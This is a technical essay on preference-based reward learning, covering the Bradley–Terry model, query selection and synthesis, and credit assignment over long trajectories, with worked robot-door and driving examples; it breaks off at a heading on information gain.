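# Synthesising trajectories for preference queries in reward learning, and assigning credit over long behaviours

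## How a reward is learned from comparisons, and why recorded behaviour makes poor questions

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent from comparisons between pieces of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment returns a number, the reward, after every action, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy (the rule that maps each state to an action) to maximise the total reward. Somebody has to write the reward function, and for many tasks nobody knows how. Preference-based methods instead collect judgements about which of two recorded behaviours is better, fit a reward function to those judgements, and train the policy on that function.

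One task in Meta-World, a suite of simulated manipulation problems, is to open a door with a robot arm. A hand-written reward would have to track the door's angle and specify how much reward to give the arm for reaching the handle before anything has moved. On real hardware, even the measurement is difficult, and *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) cites robot work that needed accelerometers just to detect that a door had opened. It is much easier for a person to watch two clips of the arm and compare them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses comparisons instead of scores because it found that people compare clips far more consistently than they grade them.

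A trajectory is the record of one attempt at the door, a sequence of states and actions $(s_1,a_1),\dots,(s_T,a_T)$. A segment is a shorter stretch of a trajectory. A preference query shows two trajectories or segments to an answerer, who picks the better one, calls it a tie, or says they can't tell. The answerer can be a person, a script with access to the true reward, or an AI model. The reward model, usually a neural network, takes the state and action at one step and outputs a number $\hat r(s_t,a_t)$.

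### From an answer to a reward

The answers concern whole segments and the reward model scores single steps, so something has to connect the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Add up the predicted rewards over each segment, and assume that the chance of preferring A to B depends on the two sums like this:

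$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s_t^A,a_t^A)\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s_t^A,a_t^A)\right)+\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s_t^B,a_t^B)\right)}$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator by the first exponential gives $1/(1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)})$, where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the sums, so the probability depends only on the difference between them. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

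Suppose that in segment A the gripper reaches the handle and starts to pull, and the reward model outputs 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 for its three steps. In segment B the gripper brushes the handle and drifts off, with outputs 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. The sums are 1.4 and 0.6, the difference is 0.8, and the predicted chance that the answerer prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-0.8})\approx 0.69$.

Fitting the reward model means making such predictions agree with the answers. Write each answer as a pair of weights, $\mu(A)$ and $\mu(B)$: (1, 0) if A won, (0, 1) if B won, (½, ½) for a tie. The cross-entropy loss over the set $D$ of answered queries is then

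$$L=-\sum_{(A,B,\mu)\in D}\big[\mu(A)\log P(A\succ B)+\mu(B)\log P(B\succ A)\big]$$

If the answerer picks A in the example, the loss is $-\ln 0.69\approx 0.37$. If the answerer picks B, the loss is $-\ln 0.31\approx 1.17$, and training corrects the current outputs more strongly. A tie gives a loss of 0.77, which training reduces by bringing the two sums closer together. Christiano and colleagues leave "can't tell" answers out of the dataset, so these contribute nothing. Each answer corrects every step's output within a segment equally, because the formula contains only the sum. Working out which step deserved the correction is the separate problem of credit assignment.

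*PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that has language models draft and label trajectories, but it prints this loss with the two labels swapped. Minimising the loss as printed would train the reward model to score the rejected trajectory higher.

Under the plain formula, the chance of a mistake goes to zero as the reward gap grows, but people hit the wrong key at a roughly constant rate however obvious the answer. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random, an amendment worth including from the start. It barely changes the 0.69, which becomes $0.9\times0.69+0.05\approx0.67$, but it caps the loss from any single answer at $-\ln 0.05\approx 3$. This limits the damage from mislabelling an obvious case, such as a clip of a door swinging wide open.

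### The training loop

A reward model fitted once to a fixed set of answers is not enough, so reward learning and policy training take turns:

1. The current policy acts in the environment, and a buffer stores the resulting trajectories.
2. A selection rule cuts segments from the buffer and pairs them up.
3. The answerer compares each pair, and the answers join the dataset.
4. The training code refits the reward model to all the answers so far.
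5. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to earn more of the new reward, and the loop returns to step 1.

Implementations differ mostly in timing. Christiano and colleagues run acting, answering queries and refitting the reward model in parallel. In *PEBBLE*, Lee and colleagues stop at regular intervals for a session of queries, then recompute the reward of every step in the buffer so that the policy doesn't learn from an outdated model's rewards. This relabelling made a large difference on their four-legged walking task.

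It is important to keep asking new questions during training, because an improving policy reaches states that no earlier question covered. Once an arm has learned to grip the handle, for example, new questions are needed about pulling. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their queries at the beginning of training, the reward model captured only part of the task, and the policy exploited the missing part. On the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points without trying to score, so volleys went on indefinitely.

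Answers from people are scarce, and a question that yields no usable answer still takes up their time. For simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues used clips of about 1.5 seconds, and with 700 answers from people their agents came close to those trained on the true reward. Their contractors took three to five seconds per query, so each experiment needed between about half an hour and five hours of human time. Wang and colleagues give a much higher figure in their conference slides, about 10,000 comparisons and 84 hours, or roughly thirty seconds per answer, but they cite no source for it. Tasks and clips vary, so neither figure applies directly to a new robot.

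Longer clips are one way to get more out of each question. Christiano and colleagues found them more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. Because people need some time to understand a clip whatever its length, they chose the shortest clip for which judging time grew in proportion to length. Adjusting clip length improves the format of the question, but its content still depends on what the agent happened to do.

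### Choosing pairs from the pool

The simplest selection rule for step 2 is to draw pairs at random. A better rule would compute the expected value of information for each candidate pair, which is how much its answer is expected to improve the eventual policy. Nobody can compute this for a realistic problem, because it requires averaging over everything the retrained policy might do. Practical systems instead use an acquisition score, which is an easier-to-compute estimate of how much the learner would learn from the answer.

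The most common score is ensemble disagreement. It is computed by training several reward models on the same answers, each from a different random starting point or on a different resampling of the data, and comparing their predictions for every candidate query. The answerer then gets the queries with the most widely spread predictions. Christiano and colleagues used three reward models and drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they intended to ask about. If the three models give A a 90%, 50% and 20% chance of winning, the variance is about 0.08 and the pair is worth asking about, but if they give 52%, 50% and 48%, the variance is about 0.0003 and the pair stays in the pool.

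A related method, entropy sampling, uses a single reward model and picks the pairs whose predicted preference is closest to 50%. A prediction can be near 50% because the model has too little data or because the two segments are equally good, and there is much to learn only in the first case. Disagreement between several models can in principle distinguish the two cases, but three networks trained on the same small dataset do so only roughly.

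Selecting queries by score helps less than one might hope. In *PEBBLE*, Lee and colleagues found that both scores beat random selection on the four-legged robot but did no better on simpler walking and running tasks. Christiano and colleagues call their own score a crude approximation and report that it made performance worse on some tasks. Selecting by score seems to help on hard problems, but even there random selection is worth running alongside it as a check.

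More fundamentally, a selection rule can only rank what the pool contains. If no recording shows the arm pulling the handle, no scoring method can select a question about pulling. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) learns a representation that places two segments far apart when people can distinguish them, and uses it to pick clearer queries from existing data. It selects better questions than rival methods do, but only about behaviour that has already been recorded.

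### Why the early questions are the worst

At the beginning of training, the policy is a neural network with random weights, so the arm twitches and wanders, and the door stays shut in every recording. A person comparing two of these recordings has no good way to say which is the better attempt at opening the door.

The Bradley–Terry model quantifies the difficulty. Suppose the true rewards sum to 0.03 in one failed attempt and 0.02 in another, because the gripper happened to drift slightly nearer the handle in the first. A person who follows the model perfectly prefers the first attempt with probability 0.5025, so a single answer is almost a coin toss. If the person guesses, the dataset gains a label that is wrong about half the time. Saying they can't tell takes up their time without adding to the dataset. A tie is at least truthful, and a few ties are useful, but a hundred ties among failures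 mostly show that failures are alike.

*DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between clips that look different and clips that a person can rank. If one arm waves at the ceiling and the other scrapes along the table, the clips look nothing alike, but a person can't rank them if both are equally far from what they want. To be rankable, the clips must differ in a way that matters for the task.

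These bad questions make up a substantial share of the queries. In their robotics experiments, Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of all comparisons from a randomly initialised policy, or 175 in a run of 700. A reward model fitted to near-random answers gives the policy little to improve on, so the next batch of recordings can be as uninformative as the last. On the Atari games, they trained the reward model for a while before letting the policy learn from it, to lower the risk of the policy going irreversibly wrong.

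Published experiments can hide these problems because most of them use a scripted answerer. A perfect script adds up the true rewards and picks the larger sum, even when the sums differ only in the third decimal place, so it never has trouble choosing between two hopeless attempts at a door. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark with more lifelike scripts. One declines to answer if the better segment falls below a threshold, another declares a tie if the sums are close, and others err 10% of the time, choose with Bradley–Terry randomness, or give more weight to the end of the clip. Wrong labels often hurt performance badly. On the four-legged robot, though, scripts that skipped poor pairs or declared ties led to better policies than the perfect script did, so forcing a choice on a near-tie seems to do some harm even when the choice is correct.

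A good question has to do more than be easy to answer. With a budget of 2,000 queries on the same robot, Lee and colleagues counted ties in *B-Pref* and found that uncertainty-based selection drew more of them than the other rules and still produced the better policies. Comparing an open door with a closed one is easy, but after the first few such questions the reward model learns nothing more from them. The useful questions are those where the answerer is fairly sure but the reward model's prediction is uncertain, and early recordings contain very few of them.

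### Making better behaviour to ask about

One remedy is to change how the agent collects its recordings. *PEBBLE* has the agent explore for 10,000 steps before the first query, using a substitute reward equal to the logarithm of the distance between the current state and its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the states already visited. Unfamiliar states give a high reward, so the agent visits a wider range of states and its movements become more coherent. On the four-legged robot, this improved both the speed of learning and the final result. However, the substitute reward does not refer to a door, and a robot arm can reach many new positions without ever pulling a handle.

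In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa and colleagues address another reason recordings resemble each other, which is that each policy in the usual loop is a small update of the previous one. *DAPPER* trains a new policy from scratch after every reward update and compares trajectories across policies. A second learned model predicts whether a person could rank a given pair, and the new policy gets part of its reward for behaviour that this model predicts a person could rank against that of earlier policies. On legged robots this took fewer queries than earlier methods, but it requires a lot of simulation. With the paper's settings, each new policy uses nearly five million simulated steps and provides ten queries.

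Query synthesis goes further and constructs trajectories for the question, so no policy has to produce them by chance. In the door example, it could take a recording in which the gripper reaches the handle and produce a second trajectory in which the gripper reaches the same handle but fails to close.

The idea is as old as the term "trajectory preference query", which *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) used for a pair of short runs that start from the same state. The learner kept a probability distribution over the policy the expert had in mind. To make a query, it picked a start state and drew two candidate policies from the distribution. If their runs from that state differed enough, it simulated both and asked the expert which came closer to the desired behaviour. This required a simulator that could start from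 any state. The policies were simple functions of hand-made features, and the expert in the experiments was a script.

Five years later, Christiano and colleagues applied the approach to deep neural networks and much harder tasks, with real people answering. They dropped the assumption that the system could be reset to an arbitrary state, so their segments came from the agent's own recordings and generally started in different places. They acknowledged that this makes a comparison harder to interpret, since one clip may look better only because the arm started closer to the door. It was a reasonable compromise, and it made selection from a pool the standard design.

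Anyone who goes back to synthesis has to decide how to make the trajectories. Given a simulator, an optimiser can search for the start states and actions that make the best question. Without one, the options include a learned dynamics model (a predictor of the next state), edits to a few steps of a recording, re-runs on the real machine, and new combinations of old pieces. The choice of method limits who or what can label the result. A person can judge a video of a door but hardly a table of joint angles, a script needs a true reward, which nobody has outside benchmarks, and an AI model is cheap but makes mistakes of its own. Some methods use no labeller and assume that the constructed trajectory is the better or the worse of the pair. Somebody also has to check the learned reward on behaviour that no one constructed, because a model fitted to clips in which the gripper passes through the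 handle may give a high reward to something no real arm can do.

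## What a preference over a whole trajectory leaves undecided

When a person prefers the clip in which the door opens, the dataset records which clip they chose but not which moment made them choose it. The Bradley–Terry loss helps little with credit assignment.

### Every step gets the same correction

Suppose the answerer preferred A, so the loss is $-\log P(A\succ B)$. Differentiating it with respect to the reward model's output at a single step gives

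$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat r(s_t^A,a_t^A)}=-(1-P),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat r(s_t^B,a_t^B)}=+(1-P)$$

where $P$ is short for $P(A\succ B)$. Neither expression depends on $t$. In the earlier door example $P$ was 0.69, so training raises every step of A with strength 0.31 and lowers every step of B with strength 0.31. The step where the arm pulls the handle gets no more credit than the step where it approaches.

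Learning still works because the same states appear in many queries. Suppose a state with the door ajar appears in 40 winning segments and 2 losing ones, while a state with the arm above the table appears in 30 of each. The corrections to the predicted reward for the arm state roughly cancel, while the predicted reward for the door state keeps rising. Neural networks extend this to similar states, because similar inputs tend to get similar outputs.

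Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a trajectory by a vector $x$ that counts its visits to each state–action pair. Its total reward is $r^\top x$, where $r$ lists the reward for each pair, and the preference between trajectories $A$ and $B$ depends only on $r^\top(x_A-x_B)$. State–action pairs that both trajectories visit equally often therefore drop out. If the gripper pulls every time it touches the handle, and never pulls otherwise, the counts of touches and pulls always match. No number of answers can then separate the reward for touching from the reward for pulling until some trajectory contains one without the other.

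If the segments all have the same length, the entries of $x_A-x_B$ also sum to zero, so adding a constant to every reward changes no prediction. This is harmless when all episodes have the same length, but not when success ends the episode. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a grid world where the reward is −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal. If adding a constant changes that reward to +1, the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. An arm whose episodes end when the door opens could learn to keep it shut for the same reason. Fixed-length episodes prevent this, and many implementations already use them.

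### A four-step example

In trajectory A, the arm approaches the door, grips the handle, pulls the door open and lets go, with true rewards 0, 0, 1, 0. In trajectory B, the arm stays in the same position for four steps and earns 0 at each. The total rewards differ by 1, so the true reward predicts that the answerer prefers A with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})\approx0.73$.

A different reward model could output 0.25 at each step of A and 0 for hanging still. The sums would still be 1 and 0, and the prediction would still be 0.73, so more queries comparing A and B would not distinguish the two rewards.

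Let A′ be a copy of A with only step 3 changed, to the hanging position from B. Under the true reward, A and A′ sum to 1 and 0, so the predicted probability that A is preferred is still 0.73. Under the spread-out reward, they sum to 1 and 0.75, and the probability is only 0.56. If the answerer picks A, the loss is 0.31 under the true reward and 0.58 under the spread-out one. The three shared steps cancel, so the correction only raises the reward for the pull and lowers the reward for the hanging position.

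The reward model could also fit this answer by leaving the pull at 0.25 and lowering the hanging position to −0.75. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, face the same choice when they correct a hand-written reward that ranks a pair wrongly, since they could raise the winner's reward or lower the loser's. They favour lowering the loser's, because when hand-written rewards are wrong, they are usually too high. In the door example, B decides between the two options, because it contains the hanging position four times and a value of −0.75 would move the prediction for A against B from 0.73 to 0.98. It therefore helps to use replacement states that already appear in many answered queries.

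Let A″ be a copy of A changed only at step 1. The true rewards sum to 1 on both sides, so the right answer is "no difference". The spread-out reward predicts a 0.56 probability that A is preferred, so training on a tie lowers the reward it gives the approach. The correction is small, at 0.06 compared with 0.44 for the answer about A′, but it changes the reward at the right step. Unlike a tie between two hopeless attempts, this tie shows specifically that approaching is worth no more than hanging still. An interface that discards "can't tell" answers should therefore offer "no difference" as a separate button.

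Let the rewards of A's four steps, relative to hanging still, be $a,b,c,d$. Comparing A with B gives $a+b+c+d=1$, comparing A with A′ gives $c=1$, and comparing A with A″ gives $a=0$. Together these give $b+d=0$, and one more edited copy would determine $b$ and $d$ separately. Four unknowns need four independent comparisons, whether the trajectories are recorded or constructed, and each comparison needs enough answers to estimate a probability. Edited copies don't reduce the number of comparisons, but each gives an equation with one unknown, while the equation from a recorded pair can contain dozens. A believable edit also has to be physically possible, since an arm that never gripped the handle can't be pulling it a step later.

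### When the ambiguity does harm

Some of this ambiguity doesn't matter. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what ambiguity would remain after infinitely many answers that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Comparisons of fragments of every length, including single steps, determine the reward of every possible transition. Comparisons of only whole trajectories from the start still allow potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi(s)$ is a number chosen for each state and $\gamma$ is the discount applied to later rewards. Along a trajectory the additions cancel, apart from the starting state's, so the comparisons don't change as long as every starting state has the same $\Phi$. The optimal policies don't change either.

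On A alone, the spread-out reward looks like potential shaping, because it only moves credit between steps of one trajectory. The two differ on other trajectories. If the agent approaches the door and hovers there for 100 steps, the spread-out reward gives it a total of 25, compared with 1 for opening the door and letting go. Without discounting, true potential shaping would add no reward for hovering, because the potential stays the same from one step to the next. Misplaced credit is therefore most dangerous in a state where the agent can stay.

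A script that always picks the trajectory with the larger reward sum leaves more undecided than a noisy person does, because its answers reveal only the order of the two sums. If a Bradley–Terry answerer picks A 73% of the time, that frequency also reveals the size of the gap. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning some points or losing 10. The script ranks winning above safety and safety above losing whether a win is worth 9 points or 11, so its answers can't show whether the gamble is worth taking, which it is at 11 but not at 9.

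Skalse and colleagues assume unlimited data. When a project has only a few hundred answers, many reward functions fit them, and which one the reward model learns depends as much on the network and its training as on the answers.

### Why length makes it worse

When trajectories are longer, each preference depends on more unknown rewards, and the reward model's errors accumulate. If its output is off by about 0.1 at each step, independently, the error in a 100-step sum is about $0.1\times\sqrt{100}=1$, as large as the reward for opening the door. The model can then misrank two trajectories even if it has learned the reward for the decisive step perfectly.

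Suppose exactly one step in a 100-step trajectory caused the preference, and the answerer never makes a mistake. The first question compares the original with a copy whose first 50 steps are replaced with worthless behaviour. If the answerer prefers the original, the decisive step is among those 50, and if there is no difference, it is in the other half. Halving the remaining candidates with each further question leaves at most 25, then 13, 7, 4, 2 and 1, so seven questions are enough. Changing one step at a time could take 99 questions.

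Noise means this takes far more questions. With a reward gap of 1, a Bradley–Terry answerer picks the better trajectory only 73% of the time. An information-theoretic estimate puts the minimum number of questions for this design at about four times that for a design that compares two edited copies with each other, one with the first half of the candidates replaced and one with the second half. In that design, whichever copy keeps the decisive step should win, so "no difference" is never the right answer. Even so, it takes roughly 40 questions to find the step reliably. Halving also stops working if success needs two steps together. If the arm must both grip and pull, and the two steps fall in different halves, both copies fail and the answerer sees a tie.

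### Shorter segments and what people judge

Showing people shorter segments makes credit easier to assign. In a two-step segment, credit is divided between only two steps, and in a one-step segment there is nothing to divide. But when segments are short, it may be unclear what a person is judging.

The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that people compare partial return, the sum of the rewards inside each segment. Knox and colleagues argue that people compare regret, meaning how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment is

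$$\text{regret}=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\Big(\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the total reward that the best policy could still earn from state $s$. The probability of preferring a segment then depends on the difference in regret. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall but the clip ends before the crash. In the other clip, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. Partial return favours the first clip, because only the scrape costs anything within the clips. Regret favours the escape, as most viewers probably would.

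The same thing happens if the four-step trajectories are cut in half. In the first half of A the arm approaches and grips, and in the first half of B it hangs still. Neither half contains any reward, so the partial return model predicts a probability of 0.5 that A's half is preferred. If two idle steps leave too little time to open the door, B's half has a regret of 1 and A's has a regret of 0, so the regret model predicts a probability of 0.73. A learner that assumes partial return would explain this preference by assigning reward to approaching and gripping, whose true reward is 0.

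*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mix-up. An action's optimal advantage is its expected value minus that of the best action available, so it is zero for the best action and negative for any other. Regret is the sum of these shortfalls, so if people judge by regret, a reward model fitted in the usual way learns advantage instead of reward. Which steps explain the preference also depends on how people judge. Under partial return, A was preferred because of the pull, while under regret all four of its steps were optimal and B lost because of its idle steps.

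Knox and colleagues tested the two models on Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who compared segments from a grid-based delivery game. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each stretch of road took off a point or two. Regret predicted the workers' preferences better and led to better policies. This is good evidence against partial return as a general description of people, but it comes from one simple game. The regret model also assumes that people recognise optimal behaviour, which is doubtful for an unfamiliar robot. In addition, the learner has to estimate $V^*$ while the reward is still changing.

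With predictable dynamics, the two models agree if both segments begin in the same state and run to the end of the episode, because the starting values cancel and no future reward remains. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ask about whole trajectories instead of segments to limit the effect of a wrong model of human preferences. But credit assignment is hardest over whole trajectories, so longer clips reduce one problem and worsen the other. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that a shared starting state cancels the starting value even for short segments. This is a reason to compare segments re-run from a common state, although people may still disagree with the reward model about how promising each ending is.

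### Keeping track of uncertain credit

Instead of committing to one reward function, a learner can keep a probability distribution over all the functions that fit the answers. Novoseller and colleagues do this with Bayesian linear regression on the visit counts. Write $x_i$ for the difference between the two count vectors in query $i$, and $y_i$ for the answer, coded as ½ or −½. The best estimate of the reward is

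$$\hat r=M^{-1}\sum_i y_i x_i,\qquad M=\lambda I+\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$$

and the uncertainty around it is proportional to $M^{-1}$. It stays large for any combination of rewards that the compared trajectories haven't separated.

With $\lambda=1$, the answer that A beats B alone gives an estimate of 0.02 for each step of A and −0.10 for the hanging position. Adding the answer that A beats A′ raises the estimate for the pull to 0.18 and lowers the estimates for the other three steps to −0.03 and for the hanging position to −0.11. Two answers are enough to identify the right step if one of them comes from a pair that isolates it.

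The algorithm, Dueling Posterior Sampling, also uses the uncertainty to choose its queries. It draws two reward functions from the distribution, each paired with a model of how the environment behaves, and computes the best policy for each pair. It runs both policies and requests a preference between the resulting trajectories. If the credit for a step is still unclear, the two reward functions may assign it different rewards, leading the policies to behave differently. Novoseller and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the chosen policies converge on the optimal one, assuming that the probability of a preference rises linearly with the reward gap.

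The experiments used three small problems: a river with six states, random environments with ten, and a car on a hill divided into a 10-by-10 grid of positions and speeds. Over 100 runs with simulated preferences, the method performed nearly as well as an algorithm given the true rewards. It would be hard to use on a robot because its count vector must have an entry for every state–action pair. The car problem requires 300 entries, and a real arm almost never returns to exactly the same state.

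### Guessing importance from a world model

Other remedies bring in outside information about which steps matter. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2024) takes this information from a world model, a neural network trained to predict the next state from the states and actions before it. The network uses attention, which gives each earlier step a weight in the prediction. Verma and Metcalf assume that the steps most useful for predicting what follows are also the ones a person notices when judging the clip.

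They add up the reward model's current outputs over a trajectory, divide the total among the steps in proportion to attention, and use a second loss to train the outputs towards these shares. If the attention weights in the door example were 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, and the total were 1, the target for the pull would be 0.6. The preference loss still determines which trajectory should have the larger total.

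Verma and Metcalf tested their method on six Meta-World tasks and three walking and running tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, using five random seeds each and scripted answers without mistakes. They report about 20% more reward on Meta-World and 15% more on DeepMind Control, which match the gains over the average of four rival methods. Their method had a normalised score of 0.66 on Meta-World and 0.59 on DeepMind Control, compared with 0.56 and 0.48 for *PEBBLE*, on which it builds. The best rival on DeepMind Control scored 0.55, and *PEBBLE* did marginally better than their method on the four-legged robot.

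The attention weights seem to account for much of the gain. When Verma and Metcalf divided the total equally among the steps instead, performance was roughly the same as *PEBBLE*'s. On a window-opening task, their method also did better with 20% of the answers wrong than *PEBBLE* did with none wrong. But when they weighted the attention loss so heavily that the preferences had little influence, the agent learned nothing.

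The method can reward mistakes because every step's target has the same sign as the total. If the gripper slams into the frame during an otherwise good attempt, and the collision strongly affects what follows, the second loss rewards the collision. Only the preference loss can correct this. Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that people may disagree with the world model, and with each other, about which states are important.

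### Taking weights from a demonstration

If someone can record the task done well, the recording offers a more direct guide. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, find the closest demonstrated step to each step of a labelled segment and measure the distance $d_t$ between them. They turn the distances into weights

$$w_t=\frac{\exp(-d_t/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(-d_k/\tau)}$$

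where a small $\tau$ concentrates the weight on the closest matches. A weighted sum $\sum_t w_t\hat r(s_t,a_t)$ then replaces the plain sum in the Bradley–Terry formula. The correction to step $t$ of the winner becomes $w_t(1-P)$, so the steps no longer share it equally. With weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, the pull gets six times the correction that the approach gets.

Gao and colleagues first show that a standard reward model, which lacks the weights, gave nearly the same reward at every step of a box-closing task. On a peg-unplugging task, they compared the distribution of learned rewards with that of the true rewards by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. The divergence was 4.46 for the standard model and 0.48 for the weighted one. The flat rewards seem better explained by the equal correction at every step than by Gao and colleagues' account, in which the loss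 stops correcting the model once the preferred trajectory is ahead. The correction still has half its full strength when the two trajectories' summed rewards are equal, and it fades only gradually after that.

The method, called SPW, was tested on eight Meta-World tasks with one demonstration, a fixed set of recordings and five random seeds. With 200 scripted answers, SPW succeeded in 69% of attempts on average, compared with 42% for the standard reward model and 56% for the best method that used preferences alone. Neither of those had a demonstration, but the best of the other methods that did averaged only 45%. Going from 100 to 200 answers raised SPW's average by seven points, while the standard model's fell by three.

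Gao and colleagues also collected 200 answers from experienced human annotators on each of two tasks. SPW succeeded in 56% of attempts at closing the box and 70% at sweeping an object into a hole, compared with 19% and 39% for a transformer-based reward model. The test is small, but few of these methods have any results with people. When they used the same weights to divide up the total reward, as Verma and Metcalf do, success was lower on three tasks, for example 37% instead of 75% on sweeping. They attribute this to the extra loss conflicting with the preference loss, so changing the sum itself looks safer.

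SPW also depends on the demonstration covering the steps that matter. A collision with the door frame looks nothing like an expert's movements, so it gets little weight even if it is the only reason the segment lost. Similarly, one demonstration of opening a door with the handle is little help in weighting the steps of an agent that finds another good way in. The weights also sum to one within each segment, so even a segment that never comes near the demonstrated behaviour has some step marked as its most important.

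### Asking people for their reasons

People usually know why they preferred one clip, so a query can also ask for their reasons. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 human comparisons of simulated off-road driving, each between two clips with the same start, goal and obstacles. People chose a clip and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". The reward model was trained to predict the reasons as well as the choice.

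The policy learned from a mixture of a hand-written task reward and the learned human reward. With a weight of 0.1 on the human reward, the success rate was 67% using preferences alone, 73% with reasons added, and 78% with both reasons and a penalty on large or rapidly changing rewards. The penalty without reasons reached 75%. With a weight of 0.2, the penalty alone reached 82%, while reasons and penalty together reached 73%. Three annotators compared the resulting trajectories without knowing their source, and their judgments were similar. Reasons clearly helped compared with preferences alone, but the penalty did about as well and required no extra annotation.

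Neither addition locates the decisive step. The part of the network that predicts reasons averages over all the steps in the clip, so its training signal is again spread evenly. A tick beside "safe clearance" shows which criterion mattered, but it points to particular steps only if the reward model can connect it to something measurable, such as the moment when the vehicle passed closest to an obstacle. The penalty works against concentrated credit. In the four-step example, it favours 0.25 at every step over the true 0, 0, 1, 0, because the spread-out reward is smaller and never changes. It could still help in the driving task because the hand-written reward already gave credit for progress and for reaching the goal. For a robot that has to learn the whole task from preferences, the same penalty could flatten the reward at the decisive step.

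## Composing a question by optimisation when the environment can be simulated

With a simulator, an optimiser can search for a useful pair of trajectories instead of waiting for the agent to produce one. It tries out sequences of actions, computes an acquisition score for each resulting pair, and sends the best pair to the answerer. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) used this approach to learn how people want a car to drive.

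### The search loop

Most of these methods use a much simpler reward model than a neural network. The designer picks a few features that describe a trajectory $\xi$, and the reward is their weighted sum, $R(\xi)=w^\top\Phi(\xi)$, where $\Phi(\xi)$ contains the feature values and $w$ the unknown weights. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated drive using four features: how well the car keeps to the centre of a lane, how far its speed is from a target, how well it lines up with the road, and how close it comes to another car. Choosing the features settles much of the credit assignment in advance, because the learner only has to work out which of the four features mattered, not which step.

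With so few unknowns, the learner can keep a belief, meaning a probability distribution over all the possible weights. In practice a hundred or so sampled weight vectors stand in for the distribution. The loop is then:

1. Start with a belief that treats all weights as equally likely.
2. Search for the pair of trajectories with the best acquisition score under the current belief.
3. Show the pair to the answerer and record the answer.
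4. Multiply the probability of each weight vector by the chance it gave to that answer, rescale so that the probabilities sum to one, and return to step 2.

If the simulator is deterministic, the start state and the actions determine the whole trajectory, so step 2 only has to search over those. In the driving task, the search sets steering and acceleration five times per trajectory, and the simulator holds each setting for ten time steps. From a given start, 20 numbers therefore specify a pair of trajectories. Because the simulator generates the movement from these numbers, every candidate obeys the dynamics, whereas an edited recording may not.

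Suppose there are only two reward functions, equally likely. One belongs to a cautious passenger who likes a large gap to the car ahead, and the other to a hurried passenger who likes to overtake. In trajectory A the car hangs back, and in trajectory B it overtakes. The cautious passenger would pick A with probability 0.9, and the hurried one with probability 0.1. If the answer is A, the probability that the passenger is cautious rises from 50% to 90%, and a second such answer raises it to about 99%.

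Sadigh and colleagues optimised continuous trajectories among other moving vehicles. In their driving simulation, the learner converged on the desired reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions actively or didn't synthesise them. They also ran a study with people and proved a bound on the number of questions needed when the belief is log-concave, which roughly means it has a single peak. Later work found a serious flaw in their acquisition score, volume removal.

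### Volume removal

In step 4, multiplying by the chance of the answer shrinks the total probability before rescaling. Volume removal measures how much disappears. Let $\bar p(q)$ be the chance of answer $q$, averaged over the belief. If the answer is $q$, a share $1-\bar p(q)$ goes, so the expected loss is

$$V=\sum_q \bar p(q)\,\big(1-\bar p(q)\big)=1-\sum_q \bar p(q)^2$$

With two possible answers, the largest value is 0.5, and a query reaches it whenever the learner's average prediction is also 0.5. The query about hanging back or overtaking reaches it because the average of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.5.

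Now suppose both trajectories show the car overtaking in almost the same way. Each passenger would pick A with probability 0.5, so the average and the score are both 0.5 again. The answer can't distinguish the passengers, so the belief stays at 50/50.

Bıyık and colleagues prove that a pair of identical trajectories always gets the maximum volume removal score. They think volume removal works in practice because the optimiser gets stuck on more informative pairs before it finds this useless one. If they are right, a better optimiser could produce worse questions.

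An implementation that copies the expression in their proof would also compute the wrong score, because that expression squares each probability before averaging instead of after. It gives the useful driving question 0.18 and the useless one 0.5.

### Information gain

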